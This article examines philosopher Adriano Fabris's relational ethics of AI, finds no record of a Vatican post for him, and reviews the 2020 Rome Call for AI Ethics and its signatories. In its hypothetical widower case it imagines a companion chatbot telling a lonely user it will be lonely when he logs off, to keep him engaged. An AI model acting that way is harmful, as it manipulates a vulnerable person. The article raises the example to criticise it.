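# Adriano Fabris, the Rome Call for AI Ethics and Catholic AI ethics

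## Who Adriano Fabris is and which Church roles are documented

Adriano Fabris is an Italian philosopher who holds a chair of moral philosophy at the University of Pisa. He works on the ethics of communication, the philosophy of religion and the ethics of artificial intelligence. The Catholic Church has also addressed artificial intelligence, in papal texts and in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles first signed on 28 February 2020. Fabris shares several of the Church's concerns and has worked with Catholic institutions for decades, but neither the published appointment lists nor his own biographies mention a formal Vatican post. None of those biographies connects him with the Rome Call.

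Fabris started at the University of Pisa as a researcher in 1984/85, taught philosophy of religions there from 1991 and became full professor of moral philosophy in 2001. These dates come from his *Curriculum*, a University of Pisa CV that runs to December 2020. By then he had published 38 books and 183 papers. He directed the journal *Teoria*, co-directed *Filosofia e Teologia*, and had run the university's research centre on communication since 2005. In 2018 the International Karl-Otto Apel Foundation gave him its prize for communication ethics.

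From 2006 to 2008, Fabris coordinated the Pisa team in Ethicbots, an EU-funded project on ethics and robotics that involved ten European universities. He published *Ethics of Information and Communication Technology* in 2018. He is now one of the lead researchers on a strand of FAIR (Future of Artificial Intelligence Research), a programme under Italy's national recovery plan. The strand concerns the legal and ethical design of trustworthy AI systems, according to his University of Pisa staff profile. He also teaches a master's course on the ethics of AI, and his recent books include one on philosophy in the age of AI and another, with L. Perla, on teaching with AI (both 2025). In May 2026 he spoke at the conference of GARR, an Italian consortium, on whether ethics is useful for AI.

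Fabris has been a visiting professor at the Theological Faculty in Lugano, Switzerland, since 2002/03. He now also directs ReTe (Religions and Theology), a research institute at the Università della Svizzera italiana in the same city. In 2023 he published *La fede scomparsa*, a book on Christianity and the problem of believing.

### The Church bodies and the office of consultor

People often say "the Vatican" when they mean one of several institutions with different jobs. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope, and its departments are called dicasteries. From 1982, the Pontifical Council for Culture was responsible for fostering relations between the Holy See and "the realm of human culture", in the words of the Church law that Catholic-Hierarchy reproduces. Pope Francis's 2022 reform merged it with the department for Catholic education to form the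 Dicastery for Culture and Education, as The Catholic Register (2023) explained. According to Exaudi's *Pope Francis Makes Two Appointments*, Francis created a separate department for communication in June 2015 to unite the Holy See's media offices, and it took over the work of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which launched the Rome Call, is a scholarly body, not a department of the Church's central government. John Paul II founded it in 1994, and its statute gives it a task "of a prevalently scientific nature" in the defence of human life, as its chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro, explained at the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father* (2019). The Italian Bishops' Conference is the national body of Italy's bishops and is not part of the Holy See. Working for it confers no office in the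 Church's central government.

A consultor is an expert whom the pope formally appoints to advise a department of the Holy See. The culture council relied on its consultors for specialist knowledge (CathNews NZ, *Four new appointments to Pontifical Council for Culture, all women*, 2019). The office is separate from any other Church role the person holds. Ivan Maffeis, for instance, was already under-secretary of the Italian Bishops' Conference, a separate institution from the Holy See, when Francis made him a consultor for communication in 2017.

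### Ties without an office

The same distinction applies to Fabris's work in Lugano. The theology faculty there is linked to the Church, but teaching at it does not make a professor an adviser to the pope's departments. Andrea Stabellini, a priest who teaches at the faculty, became a consultor for culture and education through a separate papal appointment in 2023, and Fabris has no such appointment.

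Fabris's CV also lists him as a board member of the Centro Universitario Cattolico, a Catholic university centre in Rome, from 2008 to at least 2020. The entry does not mention any department of the Holy See, although this role sounds more like a Vatican post than any of his other documented roles. His later biographies omit the position, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

He is also one of the presenters of *Ascolta si fa sera*, a programme of religious reflections on Radio 1, a channel of Italy's public broadcaster. Speaking about faith on the radio needs no papal mandate. The channel's director, Antonio Preziosi, did become a consultor for social communications in 2011, but again through a separate appointment.

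Fabris also wrote an essay on Pope Francis's 2024 message about AI. Catholic publishers and dioceses often commission texts and lectures from philosophers. Such a commission may bring a philosopher's ideas to the attention of Church officials, but it does not make him a consultor. An author's agreement with a papal message is also no evidence that he helped to prepare it.

### The appointment lists

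The Holy See Press Office publishes the names of consultors when the pope appoints them. Its bulletin (Holy See Press Office, 2011) lists eleven whom Benedict XVI chose for the Pontifical Council for Culture in December 2011, among them the architect Santiago Calatrava, the neuroscientist Wolf Singer and the philosopher Francesc Torralba Roselló. The Holy See Press Office's *Bollettino N. 0488* (2014) adds thirteen, including Marguerite Léna, who taught philosophy in Paris. Fabris is in neither group. The council did recruit lay teachers of philosophy, so his profession does not explain his absence.

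Fabris is missing from the two later rounds as well. The eleven consultors in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2019) include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who lectured in morality and bioethics at Rome's Gregorian University. Benanti's career shows how formal involvement with the Vatican on AI appears in the records. He was a member of the Academy for Life by January 2019, became a consultor for culture that November, and appeared again in the bulletin of the Holy See Press Office (2023), when Francis staffed the merged Dicastery for Culture and Education. Detroit Catholic's *Pope names members of Dicastery for Culture and Education* described the 2023 appointments as "a full slate", with 34 members and some 40 consultors. Ten of those consultors had been appointed to the old culture council in 2011, 2014 or 2019. If Fabris had joined the council at some other date,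 he would have had a fair chance of reappearing in 2023.

The evidence on communication roles is more uneven. For the years before 2015, Vatican Information Service's *Other Pontifical Acts* (2011) names eleven consultors to the old Pontifical Council for Social Communications, and Fabris is not among them. But the list covers only one of several rounds of appointments. It also omits the psychologist Leticia Soberón Mainero, whom the Holy See describes as a former consultor to the same council, so she must have been appointed at another time. Fabris's absence is therefore only weak evidence that he was not a consultor.

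Appointments of consultors are much better documented after 2015, and Fabris is not among those named in the following sources. Vatican Radio reported the names of thirteen consultors in April 2017. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021) added Daniel Arasa of the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross, and its *Resignations and Appointments* (2022) added another ten.

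One of the ten, Antonio Cisternino, comes from Pisa. He is a professor who heads the University of Pisa's information system, and he is a consultor of the Dicastery for Communication. Fabris teaches communication ethics and directs a centre for communication at the same university, so someone who half-remembers that a Pisa professor advises the Holy See on communication could easily attribute the post to him.

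The Holy See's *Members of the Dicastery for Communication*, in a version from April 2024, is a complete roster that lists 21 consultors, including Cisternino but not Fabris, so Fabris was not a consultor at that date. The separate notices from 2017, 2021 and 2022 are incomplete, because none of them mentions Jean-Marie Montel, a French media executive who is on the roster. His appointment must have come in another notice.

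Fabris's own CV helps to fill such gaps. It lists even a ministerial committee on wellbeing in schools and another on digital devices in the classroom, on each of which he served for about a year, so he would probably have listed an appointment by the pope. But the CV is incomplete, since it stops in 2020 and omits his radio work. For later years there are three shorter biographies: his Pisa staff profile, the entry in FISP's *Adriano Fabris* (FISP is the international federation of philosophical societies, and he sits on its steering committee) and the 2026 conference page, GARR's *Adriano Fabris*. All three mention ReTe, and none mentions a Vatican post. Short biographies are selective, but two of these include the board of a foundation in Bologna, so it would be odd for them to omit a current consultorship.

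A formal consultorship is therefore very unlikely, most clearly for communication in 2024 and culture in 2023. Bulletins do not record informal advice, such as a phone call with an official or comments on a draft, and a philosopher may not list it in his CV. The lists therefore cannot rule out that Fabris has advised informally, but they give no reason to think he has.

### The Academy's workshops and the Courtyard of the Gentiles

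In January 2019 the Academy for Life had 151 members, including 45 ordinary and 88 corresponding members. The pope appoints ordinary members for five years, while the Academy's governing council chooses corresponding members, according to a notice FIAMC carried before the Academy's relaunch. A search of papal appointments alone could therefore miss more than half of the members, so Fabris's CV is again the better evidence. Its long section on memberships does not list the Academy.

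The Academy held two workshops close to his field. The first, in February 2019, was on "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health". Fabris would have been a plausible guest, since he had led a team on the subject more than ten years earlier. An announcement on the Dutch site Medische Ethiek named three confirmed speakers, the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the German professor Christiane Woopen. Fabris could still have been among the others, because the workshop had a dozen speakers according to The Catholic Register's *Robotics needs ethical guidelines, speakers say at Vatican meeting* (2019). For 2019, his CV lists lectures in Claremont, Seville and Nagoya but not at the Vatican. This is only weak evidence that he did not speak there, because the CV presents the list as a selection.

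The evidence is firmer for the February 2020 workshop, "The 'good' algorithm?". The programme that Fundación Pablo VI published lists the speakers alphabetically, and Fabris is not among them. An academic from Pisa did help publicise the event. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a bioengineer at the city's Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, which is separate from Fabris's university, spoke beside Benanti and the Academy's president, Vincenzo Paglia, at the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020).

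The list of speakers doesn't show whether Fabris was in the audience. *Vatican workshop on ethics in AI open to public* (Watkins, 2020) reported that anyone could attend after registering online. The Italian site OFCS put the attendance at the Academy's 160 members plus 300 registered researchers, experts and university teachers from four continents. Fabris, a moral philosopher from Pisa, could have been among the 300 without leaving a record. Even if he was, attendance would not show that he helped draft the Rome Call, which its first signatories endorsed the day after the two days of discussion.

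The Courtyard of the Gentiles (*Cortile dei Gentili*) is a foundation for dialogue between believers and non-believers. Its scientific council works closely with the Dicastery for Culture and Education, and in May 2023 it published a collective volume on AI, Cortile dei Gentili's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023). Fabris did not contribute, although the subject fits his interests, and he is not among the council members whose biographies close the book. Benanti wrote the chapter on the history of AI, Eugenio Mazzarella of Naples the one on philosophy, and the economist Stefano Zamagni one of the two on ethics. The council members listed include Alberto Pirni, another moral philosopher in Pisa, who is at Sant'Anna.

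Fabris is president of the *Consulta Nazionale di Filosofia*, Italy's national philosophy council. Despite the similar name, this is a post in Italian academic philosophy, not a seat on the Courtyard's council, the *Consulta Scientifica*, or a consultorship.

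## Fabris's ethics of the relation between people and machines

Fabris's work on AI belongs to relational ethics, which starts from people's relations and asks what makes those relations good. Many other ethical theories start from the character of the person who acts or from the results of the action. Fabris thinks these theories apply poorly once machines also act. His argument begins with what communication devices do and ends with the question of who is responsible for them.

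### From using devices to living among them

Fabris's argument starts from a contrast between simple tools and technological systems, according to *Recensione a "Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione"* (Fossa, 2019), a review of Fabris's 2018 book. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, whereas technological systems increasingly run without human supervision, and those with AI also learn from their interactions with their surroundings.

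Communication devices also create places in which people spend their time. In his April 2021 lecture *Per un'ecologia degli ambienti digitali*, Fabris argued that communication opens a space that people share, which engineers leave out when they describe it, as they usually do, as the transmission of data from a sender to a receiver. Novelists and film directors have always made worlds in this way. Computers and phones now do it constantly and worldwide, partly outside human control, since devices also exchange data with each other. Fabris calls the result the "infosphere", a word he borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and describes it as an environment made up of many environments.

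A phone is more than a tool because people live partly online, so ethics needs more than rules for using it. People must also decide how to live online and how much room to give online life beside the offline world. Devices act in online environments too, so human action there becomes interaction. Fabris therefore distinguishes an ethics *of* information technologies from an ethics *in* them. The ethics *of* these technologies examines the values that designers have built into devices, along with wider effects such as unequal access to knowledge. The ethics *in* them concerns how to behave online, from simple etiquette to general principles.

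In the same lecture he says that theories based on human nature, virtue or utility are hard to apply here, because they were made to guide human action. He admits that he has no room to defend this claim, and it is doubtful for utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can count the harm a machine does as easily as the harm a person does. He also still gives virtue some role. According to Fossa, the 2018 book recommends virtuous practices online, meaning those that help new relations to form.

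### Likeness, difference and responsibility

In his short essay *Etica delle macchine* ("Machine Ethics"), Fabris warns that the habit of saying machines have "intelligence", "choose" or show "empathy" leads to anthropomorphism, in which people treat machines as if they had human feelings, understanding or intentions. He compares this to Ludwig Feuerbach's theory of religion, in which people project their own qualities onto God. Once people think of machines as similar to themselves, they start to see them as competitors. Because machines are often faster, people may come to regard themselves as defective machines and submit to the technology in a kind of "voluntary servitude".

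The temptation to treat machines as human is strong. In *Problemi etici nell'uso delle ICTs*, his slides for an October 2021 talk, Fabris cited a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel on how readily people attribute human properties to moving objects. He also cited a 2018 survey by an advertising agency in which 37% of respondents said they would like a romance with Cortana, Alexa or Siri. The slides do not describe the survey's sample, so the figure illustrates the temptation but does not show how common it is.

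Fabris's remedy is to consider both the likenesses and the differences between people and machines. They must be alike enough to interact and different enough to be two parties in a relation. Both act and communicate, but they differ mainly in autonomy. As Fossa explains, Fabris reserves full autonomy for beings that can set their own norms and values and act on them. Machines have only relative autonomy, because they adapt their behaviour to norms that someone else has set. A navigation app, for example, can find a faster route, but it did not decide that speed matters more than quiet streets. In the 2021 slides, Fabris distinguishes following a procedure from choosing to follow it.

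This difference determines who is responsible. Because a machine cannot choose its norms, people must answer for them. Fabris also holds people responsible for more than they have caused, a responsibility that a machine cannot decide to take on. In a passage that appears in *Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione*, a review in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, he extends this responsibility to "the relational context itself", even where people do not fully control it.

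This demanding idea could spread responsibility so widely that nobody in particular has to act. A 2025 book of dialogues by Fabris and the computer scientist Vincenzo Ambriola is more specific. According to Fondazione Pirelli's *A book by a computer scientist and a philosopher helps us understand*, it calls for clear accountability and for separating the training of a system from its operation. This separation would make it easier to tell a developer's failures from those of a company that runs the finished system.

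### Relation as the basis of ethics

Fabris uses "relation" to mean something that happens in action itself, rather than affection or a fixed link between two things that already exist. In *Risposte ai miei critici* (Fabris 2021), a reply to five philosophers who had discussed his book *Etica e ambiguità*, he argues that action is primarily a matter of reaching out to something else, making an encounter possible and coming back to the one who acts, rather than of producing effects. For instance, when a woman greets a new neighbour, she makes a sound, but she also becomes someone the neighbour can answer.

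Fabris thinks that all action has this structure, whether a person or a machine performs it. He draws from it his basic rule that people should act to promote new relations and extend them, instead of blocking them. In the 2021 lecture, he justifies the rule by saying that a good relation is one that gives rise to others. He adds that the rule allows people to block actions that violate it, so it does not oblige anyone to keep every relation going.

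Fabris's step from the structure of action to a rule for action is open to challenge. Chiurco (2021) objected in *L'esistere preso sul serio* that Fabris uses "relation" in both ontology, the study of what exists, and ethics without distinguishing the two uses. Even if everything is connected to everything else, it does not follow that anyone ought to extend the connections.

In his reply, Fabris accepts that a connection between things is not yet an ethical relation, but he denies that such connections have value simply because they exist. Evil spreads too, he says, so people have to choose. He cites contemporary physics and the climate emergency as evidence that the world is interconnected. This interconnection gives people good reasons to act relationally, but the reasons have no moral force until people choose to act on them. He compares this to free climbing, in which a climber depends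 on the holds in the rock but cannot rest on any of them for long.

This answer avoids deriving a duty directly from a fact, but it gives Fabris little argument against someone who understands the connections and chooses to exploit them. Appealing to physics does not help, because a swindler depends on an interconnected world as much as a friend does. Fabris also argues that anyone who denies the possibility of action is already acting. Even if that is right, it proves only that people cannot avoid acting, not that they should promote relations.

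### What ethics adds to law

In *Il contenuto dell'AI Act riprende i principî etici più importanti*, Fabris (2025) asks whether the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, takes up the main ethical principles. The Act classifies AI systems by risk and prohibits some uses. Fabris found the noun "ethics" twice in the text and the adjective "ethical" eight times, compared with 36 occurrences of the verb "to prohibit" and related terms. He takes this as a sign that law and ethics have different purposes. Ethics is a search for principles that hold for all human beings, whatever state they belong to. It has to justify those principles and motivate people to follow them for some reason other than fear of sanctions.

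Fabris does not rely only on word counts, which are weak evidence of a law's moral content. He concludes, with qualifications, that the Act does have moral content. It refers explicitly to seven non-binding principles that an EU expert group published in 2019, including human oversight, transparency and fairness. It also relies, mostly implicitly, on democratic decision-making and individual rights. In his view, though, the legislators took a different approach from the expert group, asking what harm AI might do rather than when people can trust it.

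For Fabris, the most important principle behind the Act is that human beings must remain central, which requires developers to design systems over which people keep some control. He bases this on the limits of both people and AI rather than on human superiority. He grants that AI systems often perform better than people, but argues that their limits make them less reliable than their performance suggests.

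The article does not include Fabris's rule about promoting relations. It bases its ethical content on human dignity, rights and democracy, which are more familiar and more definite. Yet a year earlier, in *Towards a Relational Ethics in AI*, Fabris, Dadà and Grande (2024) had complained that AI codes around the world contain principles such as transparency, responsibility and privacy, but none about relations as such.

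In May 2026 Fabris discussed the usefulness of ethics for AI at the GARR conference in Pisa. In his slides, *Etica e intelligenza artificiale*, he rejects deregulation and gives ethics three practical tasks. Developers should train machines ethically, people need an ethical education in how to deal with them, and societies should agree on universal principles for relations among people, machines and the wider environment. The organisers' summary in GARR's *Digital autonomy through sharing* (2026) mentions only the need to build ethical principles into the design of systems.

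The slides state that a universally shared ethics is possible but do not argue for it. Fabris begins to argue for it in the reply to critics, where he describes a universal principle as a proposal that comes from one side but that everyone could accept. He closed the 2026 talk by asking whether people want machines to work beside them or to replace them. The Italian Catholic magazine Il Regno (2026) also found this question central to his latest book on philosophy and AI.

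### A lonely man and his chatbot

In an invented example of a common situation, a retired widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) write in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that millions of users form lasting emotional bonds with conversational AI.

On Fabris's approach, it is not enough to ask whether the app works or whether the man enjoys it, because the app has become part of the environment in which he lives. It stores his late wife's name and is available at three in the morning. He and the chatbot both use language, and each adjusts to what the other has just said. But the chatbot did not choose to keep him company. It follows procedures that other people chose, and it will not bear the consequences if its advice about his heart pills is wrong.

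The widower therefore has to ask himself what he wants from the chatbot. According to Fossa, Fabris advises people to look elsewhere for the kinds of communication and morality that a robot cannot offer. The chatbot may help the widower put his grief into words, but if he wants his son's forgiveness, he has to talk to his son. Fabris also thinks it very important that people can leave a virtual environment, so it matters whether the widower can skip an evening with the chatbot without distress.

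The company that makes the chatbot bears more responsibility, because it decides the chatbot's purpose. D'Ambrosio (2025), in *L'IA nella prospettiva sociologica e la devianza emozionale*, warns that algorithms now regulate emotions to maximise engagement, at the expense of authentic feeling. Suppose the company earns more the longer the man stays, and the chatbot tells him it will be lonely when he logs off. The company would then profit from the confusion between people and machines that Fabris warns against. It would be responsible even though no employee wrote the sentence, because it chose the training and the goal.

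A gentler design can also fail. De Angelis's response to Fabris, *Un'etica o un'ascetica per essere liberi e governare il nuovo mondo?*, compares AI to a mirror that offers its users everything except contradiction. A chatbot that always agrees with the widower would give him little of the difference that Fabris considers essential to a relation.

The chatbot may also affect the man's relations with other people. If the evening conversations give him the confidence to phone his sister or join a choir, his link to the chatbot has led to other relations, and Fabris's rule supports it. If he starts to cancel Sunday lunch with his daughter, the link is blocking them. Neither the chat logs nor his own satisfaction would settle which is happening, because the answer depends on his life outside the app. His daughter did not build the chatbot or cause his loneliness, but on Fabris's broad view of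 responsibility she cannot treat his isolation as none of her business.

The case is harder if the man has nobody left. The chatbot then replaces no one, so the choice between machines that work beside people and machines that replace them offers little guidance. Applying Fabris's rule would still mean considering whether the app leaves him open to meeting someone new, and what his neighbours and his town could do about his isolation.

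### Does the word "relation" encourage anthropomorphism?

Fabris tells people to treat machines as machines, yet he calls their dealings with machines a relation. In ordinary speech, people who have a relation with someone expect to matter to that person. The word could therefore encourage the widower's mistake. Neither this objection nor the one about autonomy that follows from it comes from Fabris's critics.

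Fabris can defend himself with his definition of a relation, which requires no feelings on either side and depends on the two parties being different. He also draws no conclusion about what people owe to machines, whereas Pasandi and Pasandi use a relational framework to ask whether AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration. Nothing in Fabris's argument makes the widower's attachment a reason to protect the chatbot, though that attachment may be a reason to protect the widower.

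His vocabulary is less careful than his definition. In the 2026 slides, Fabris says that machines act with some autonomy and can therefore count as "moral subjects". He also observes that words such as "intelligence" lose part of their meaning when people apply them to machines. "Relation" does too, and he would avoid some confusion by saying so. He could also use only "interaction" for machines, but that would weaken his claim that human and artificial action share one structure.

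If all action has the same relational structure, that structure cannot explain why only people are responsible. Fabris has to appeal to a property of the agent, the ability to choose one's own norms. Current chatbots can refuse a request and give reasons, which looks somewhat like choosing a norm. He could reply that developers trained them to do so. But parents and teachers also train children, so whether a norm comes from outside cannot be the whole difference. His view of responsibility therefore needs a separate account of human freedom.

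### Can an ethics of relations yield definite duties?

De Angelis asks where an ethics like Fabris's would get its criteria of good and evil, though he does not reject the project. Fabris's most direct answer is the rule about promoting relations. An obvious objection, which is not De Angelis's, is that a criminal gang that recruits well also produces new relations. Fabris concedes that evil spreads, so the ability to multiply cannot be what makes a relation good.

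Fabris could reply that a gang destroys more relations than it creates, because it ruins trust and frightens people into silence, and often that will be true. But a small, exclusive friendship may produce no further relations, and few people would call it bad for that reason. Fabris therefore needs some standard besides the number of relations to judge such cases. He has one in his article on the AI Act, where he appeals to equal dignity and to each person's chance to flourish.

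Flavia Monceri, one of the five philosophers to whom he replied in 2021, raised a different objection. Fabris reports her view as being that every activity is an exercise of power, including a philosopher's attempt to speak for everyone. He answers that if power were all there is, she would have no grounds to complain when someone imposes a view on others. He adds that a philosopher can propose a principle without imposing it, and that being relational does not make something relative. His reply works against the claim that everything is power, but it is less reassuring about the widower, who has "accepted" the company's terms of service when he has no one else to talk to.

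Fabris would also resist the demand for a list of duties. He says in the same reply that ethics has to offer more than that and make people feel involved, because people who merely obey will sooner or later rebel, and people with only rational arguments may give in to their desires. This is a plausible account of motivation, but a company that designs chatbots still needs to know what it may not do.

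His rule does support some definite prohibitions. A maker must not design a chatbot to discourage its user from seeing friends or to make leaving painful. The positive duties are much vaguer. The rule doesn't specify how many hours of conversation are too many, or whether the app must suggest that the widower call his daughter. Fabris and colleagues have proposed a design method for makers called "endless tuning", which they intend as a step-by-step way to build cooperative and responsible conduct into the joint work of people and AI systems.

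## The Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020

The Rome Call is a short text that ends with six principles for AI. These are close to a list of duties, which Fabris declines to give. Companies, universities, religious leaders and an Italian minister have signed it. Fabris has no documented part in the Rome Call, although several of its themes are close to his.

### From roboethics to the signing

The Pontifical Academy for Life's work on robotics led it to AI. In January 2019 its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, presented its upcoming assembly on roboethics at the Holy See Press Office. There, Paolo Benanti objected to the usual portrayal of AI as a rival to human beings. He thought it urgent to work out how human agents and autonomous robots can coexist, and he expressed his hope in the formula "(homo + machina) sapiens". Fabris shares the worry about rivalry but keeps humans and machines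 distinct, whereas Benanti's formula joins them. Laura Palazzani, who teaches philosophy of law, also raised the problems of psychological dependence on machines and of how builders, designers, sellers and users might share responsibility.

The next assembly, in February 2020, dealt with AI. Paglia (2021) writes in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* that people who research and produce digital systems had approached the Academy about the subject. The participants then drafted the Call together. They drew on human rights both for content and as an example of agreement between people with different worldviews. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a member of the Academy, writes in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that Church leaders led the work and submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. Even so, the Call is not an official text of the Academy. Three days before the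 signing, Paglia described it at the Holy See Press Office as "a document of shared commitments".

The signing took place on 28 February 2020 in an auditorium near Saint Peter's. Pope Francis was ill, so Paglia read out his speech. Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano for Italy's innovation ministry. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended but probably did not sign. The press release in the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) lists him only as attending, as does Paglia's article, although Kahn's *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (2020) counts him among the signers.

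### Three areas and six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has three parts, on ethics, education and rights. The ethics part starts from the principle in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that all human beings are free and equal in dignity. It requires technical progress to include everyone, serve the good of humankind and of each person, and protect the planet. Two of its rules apply directly to chatbots. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the vulnerable.

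The part on education calls for curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. It also calls for schools to teach pupils to work for the good of the community even when they gain nothing from it, and for older people to have access to offline services during the digital transition.

The Call's section on rights proposes a "duty of explanation", which covers both the purpose of an AI system and the logic of its decisions. It also supports new regulation, especially for risky technologies such as facial recognition.

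The six principles come at the end of this third part. The Rome Call's website now summarises them in *The call*, with some changes in wording.

| Principle | Text of 2020 | Summary on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | It must be possible "in principle" to explain AI systems | Everyone must be able to understand them |
| Inclusion | AI must take account of all people's needs, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate, because all people have equal dignity |
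| Responsibility (on the website, "accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always answer for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it | Systems must neither follow biases nor create them |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

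The transparency principle changed greatly. A company could meet the first version if its engineers could explain the system, but the second requires an explanation that any user can follow. The website's version of responsibility is close to Fabris's view that people must answer for machines. The reliability principle is circular in both versions because neither gives a standard for it.

### Algorethics

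Benanti turned "algorethics" into a discipline, but according to Mioli's *Algor-etica e moral-algo in difesa dell'umano nell'era delle IA* (2026), Luigi Lombardi Vallauri coined the word. Benanti set it against "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. Francis took up the term in November 2019, when he urged computer engineers to develop algorithms ethically.

Before the 2020 workshop, Benanti explained that machines choose based on numerical values, so people who want them to respect ethical values have to express those values in numbers. This is easier for some values than for others. A programmer can write a rule that deletes recorded conversations after thirty days, but it is much harder to write one that detects whether a conversation did somebody good.

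The Call uses the word "algorethics" more loosely, to mean "ethics by design", in which developers consider ethical principles from the start of their work instead of adding them to a finished product. Politicians, UN agencies, researchers and non-governmental organisations are supposed to agree on the principles. As Mioli points out, the demands of algorethics therefore apply first to the people who build the systems. This fits Fabris's account of the limited autonomy of machines.

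### What a signature commits an organisation to

According to the Rome Call's *Join Us*, organisations that endorse the Call must make concrete commitments to apply its principles, promote it among possible signatories and report on what they have done. They should not have acted in ways incompatible with the principles. In return they join a network, and the Call's website displays their endorsement.

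These conditions do not include an outside audit, a deadline for the reports or a penalty for breaking a promise. They also do not define what counts as a concrete commitment, so two companies could sign the same text and promise very different things. Paglia said at the signing that joining would require sacrifices from companies in how they develop and distribute their products. But a company that makes chatbots does not have to submit them for inspection or withdraw one that falls short.

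### Signatories up to 2026

The list of signatories has grown mostly through universities, religions and large technology companies. Eight universities, including Notre Dame, Navarra and Johannesburg, took part in a signing ceremony at a summit in October 2022 (Tech Ethics Lab, *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*). Representatives of the three Abrahamic religions signed in the Vatican on 10 January 2023 (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023). Francis received the participants, among them Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah. In his speech, he gave the example of an asylum seeker, whose fate he said nobody should leave to an algorithm (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the meeting Rome Call for A.I. Ethics*, 2023).

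In April 2024 Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of Cisco, signed the Rome Call and met Francis privately, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge to ensure ethical use*. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, signed six days later on behalf of the Church of England.

Sixteen more signatories joined in Hiroshima that July, at an event with representatives of eleven world religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism and Zoroastrianism. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cites an estimate that 85 percent of people identify with a religion, and concludes that the Call represents most people on the planet. This doesn't follow, because a religious leader's signature does not show that believers agree with the text or have even heard of it.

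The chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce on 27 October 2025. The Salesforce announcement by the Rome Call (2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier signatories from the technology industry. It does not name Facebook, Google or Amazon, whose absence Kahn noted in 2020. The announcement gives examples rather than a full list, but it would hardly have omitted Google if Google had signed.

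In November 2026 the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which had helped to organise the Hiroshima event, agreed to cooperate on AI ethics, according to the news page of the Rome Call. This latest agreement did not involve signing the Call.

According to the Rome Call's report *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), Renzo Pegoraro, who succeeded Paglia as the Academy's president, told a conference on 25 May 2026 that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", because AI cannot decide by itself what is right and the responsibility remains human. This is a promoter's assessment of the principles' relevance, and it is not evidence that signatories have followed them.

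### The principles and the widower's chatbot

The widower and his companion chatbot are a useful test of the six principles. Reliability means the chatbot must not give him wrong advice about his heart pills. Security and privacy protect his late wife's name and whatever he confides. Impartiality means he must not get worse answers because of his age or dialect. Inclusion means he should be able to use the app with poor eyesight, and the Call's part on education adds that he should not have to go online for every service. The company must answer for any harm the chatbot causes him.

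The Rome Call's transparency principle covers more when read together with its duty of explanation. If a company has trained a chatbot to keep a user talking, the user should be able to learn that this is one of the chatbot's purposes. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people would also cover a chatbot that tells a user it will be lonely when he logs off. On these points, the Call's instructions to companies are clearer than Fabris's rule about promoting relations.

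But a chatbot could satisfy all six principles and still leave the man more alone. It might be accurate, discreet and honest about being a machine, and the company might earn nothing from his extra hours, yet he could still start cancelling Sunday lunch with his daughter. The Call's introduction acknowledges that AI can influence "mental and interpersonal habits", and a generous reader could stretch the principle of inclusion to cover friendships. But none of the six principles mentions how regular use affects a person's other relationships. Fabris, Dadà and Grande made the same criticism of AI codes in general.

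Adding a seventh principle would not be simple. To find out whether the widower sees less of his daughter, the company would have to monitor his life outside the app, which would threaten his privacy. It could instead study the question with volunteers and drop features that tend to isolate them. Beyond that, preventing his isolation would depend on him and the people around him. Fabris's idea of responsibility is broader here than the Call's principle, which covers those who design and deploy AI but not a daughter or a neighbour.

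Paglia's article is closer to Fabris's views than the Call is. Paglia argues that ethics should not isolate human acts from their relations and social setting, and that digital devices are more than tools because they shape the world and people's consciences. He also warns that the term "artificial intelligence" is dangerously ambiguous. Part of the resemblance may come from Luciano Floridi, whose idea of the infosphere both men use. Paglia cites Floridi several times in his notes but does not cite Fabris.

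### Criticisms and replies

Kahn expected critics to find the Call vague and hard to enforce. He observed that it did not settle whether developers owe an explanation to users, to the people affected by a decision, or only to other experts. The website's later wording answers that question but worsens a second problem, which is that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard for anyone to interpret. Kahn also pointed out that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers run on its cloud services, and that Microsoft had just won a large Pentagon contract. Kelly said in his speech that IBM does not sell its technology to just anyone who can pay, but choosing customers carefully is different from checking what they do afterwards.

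Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that technology companies need binding and detailed policies. Her institute recommended that companies open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers, as reported in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020). The Call does not require companies to do either.

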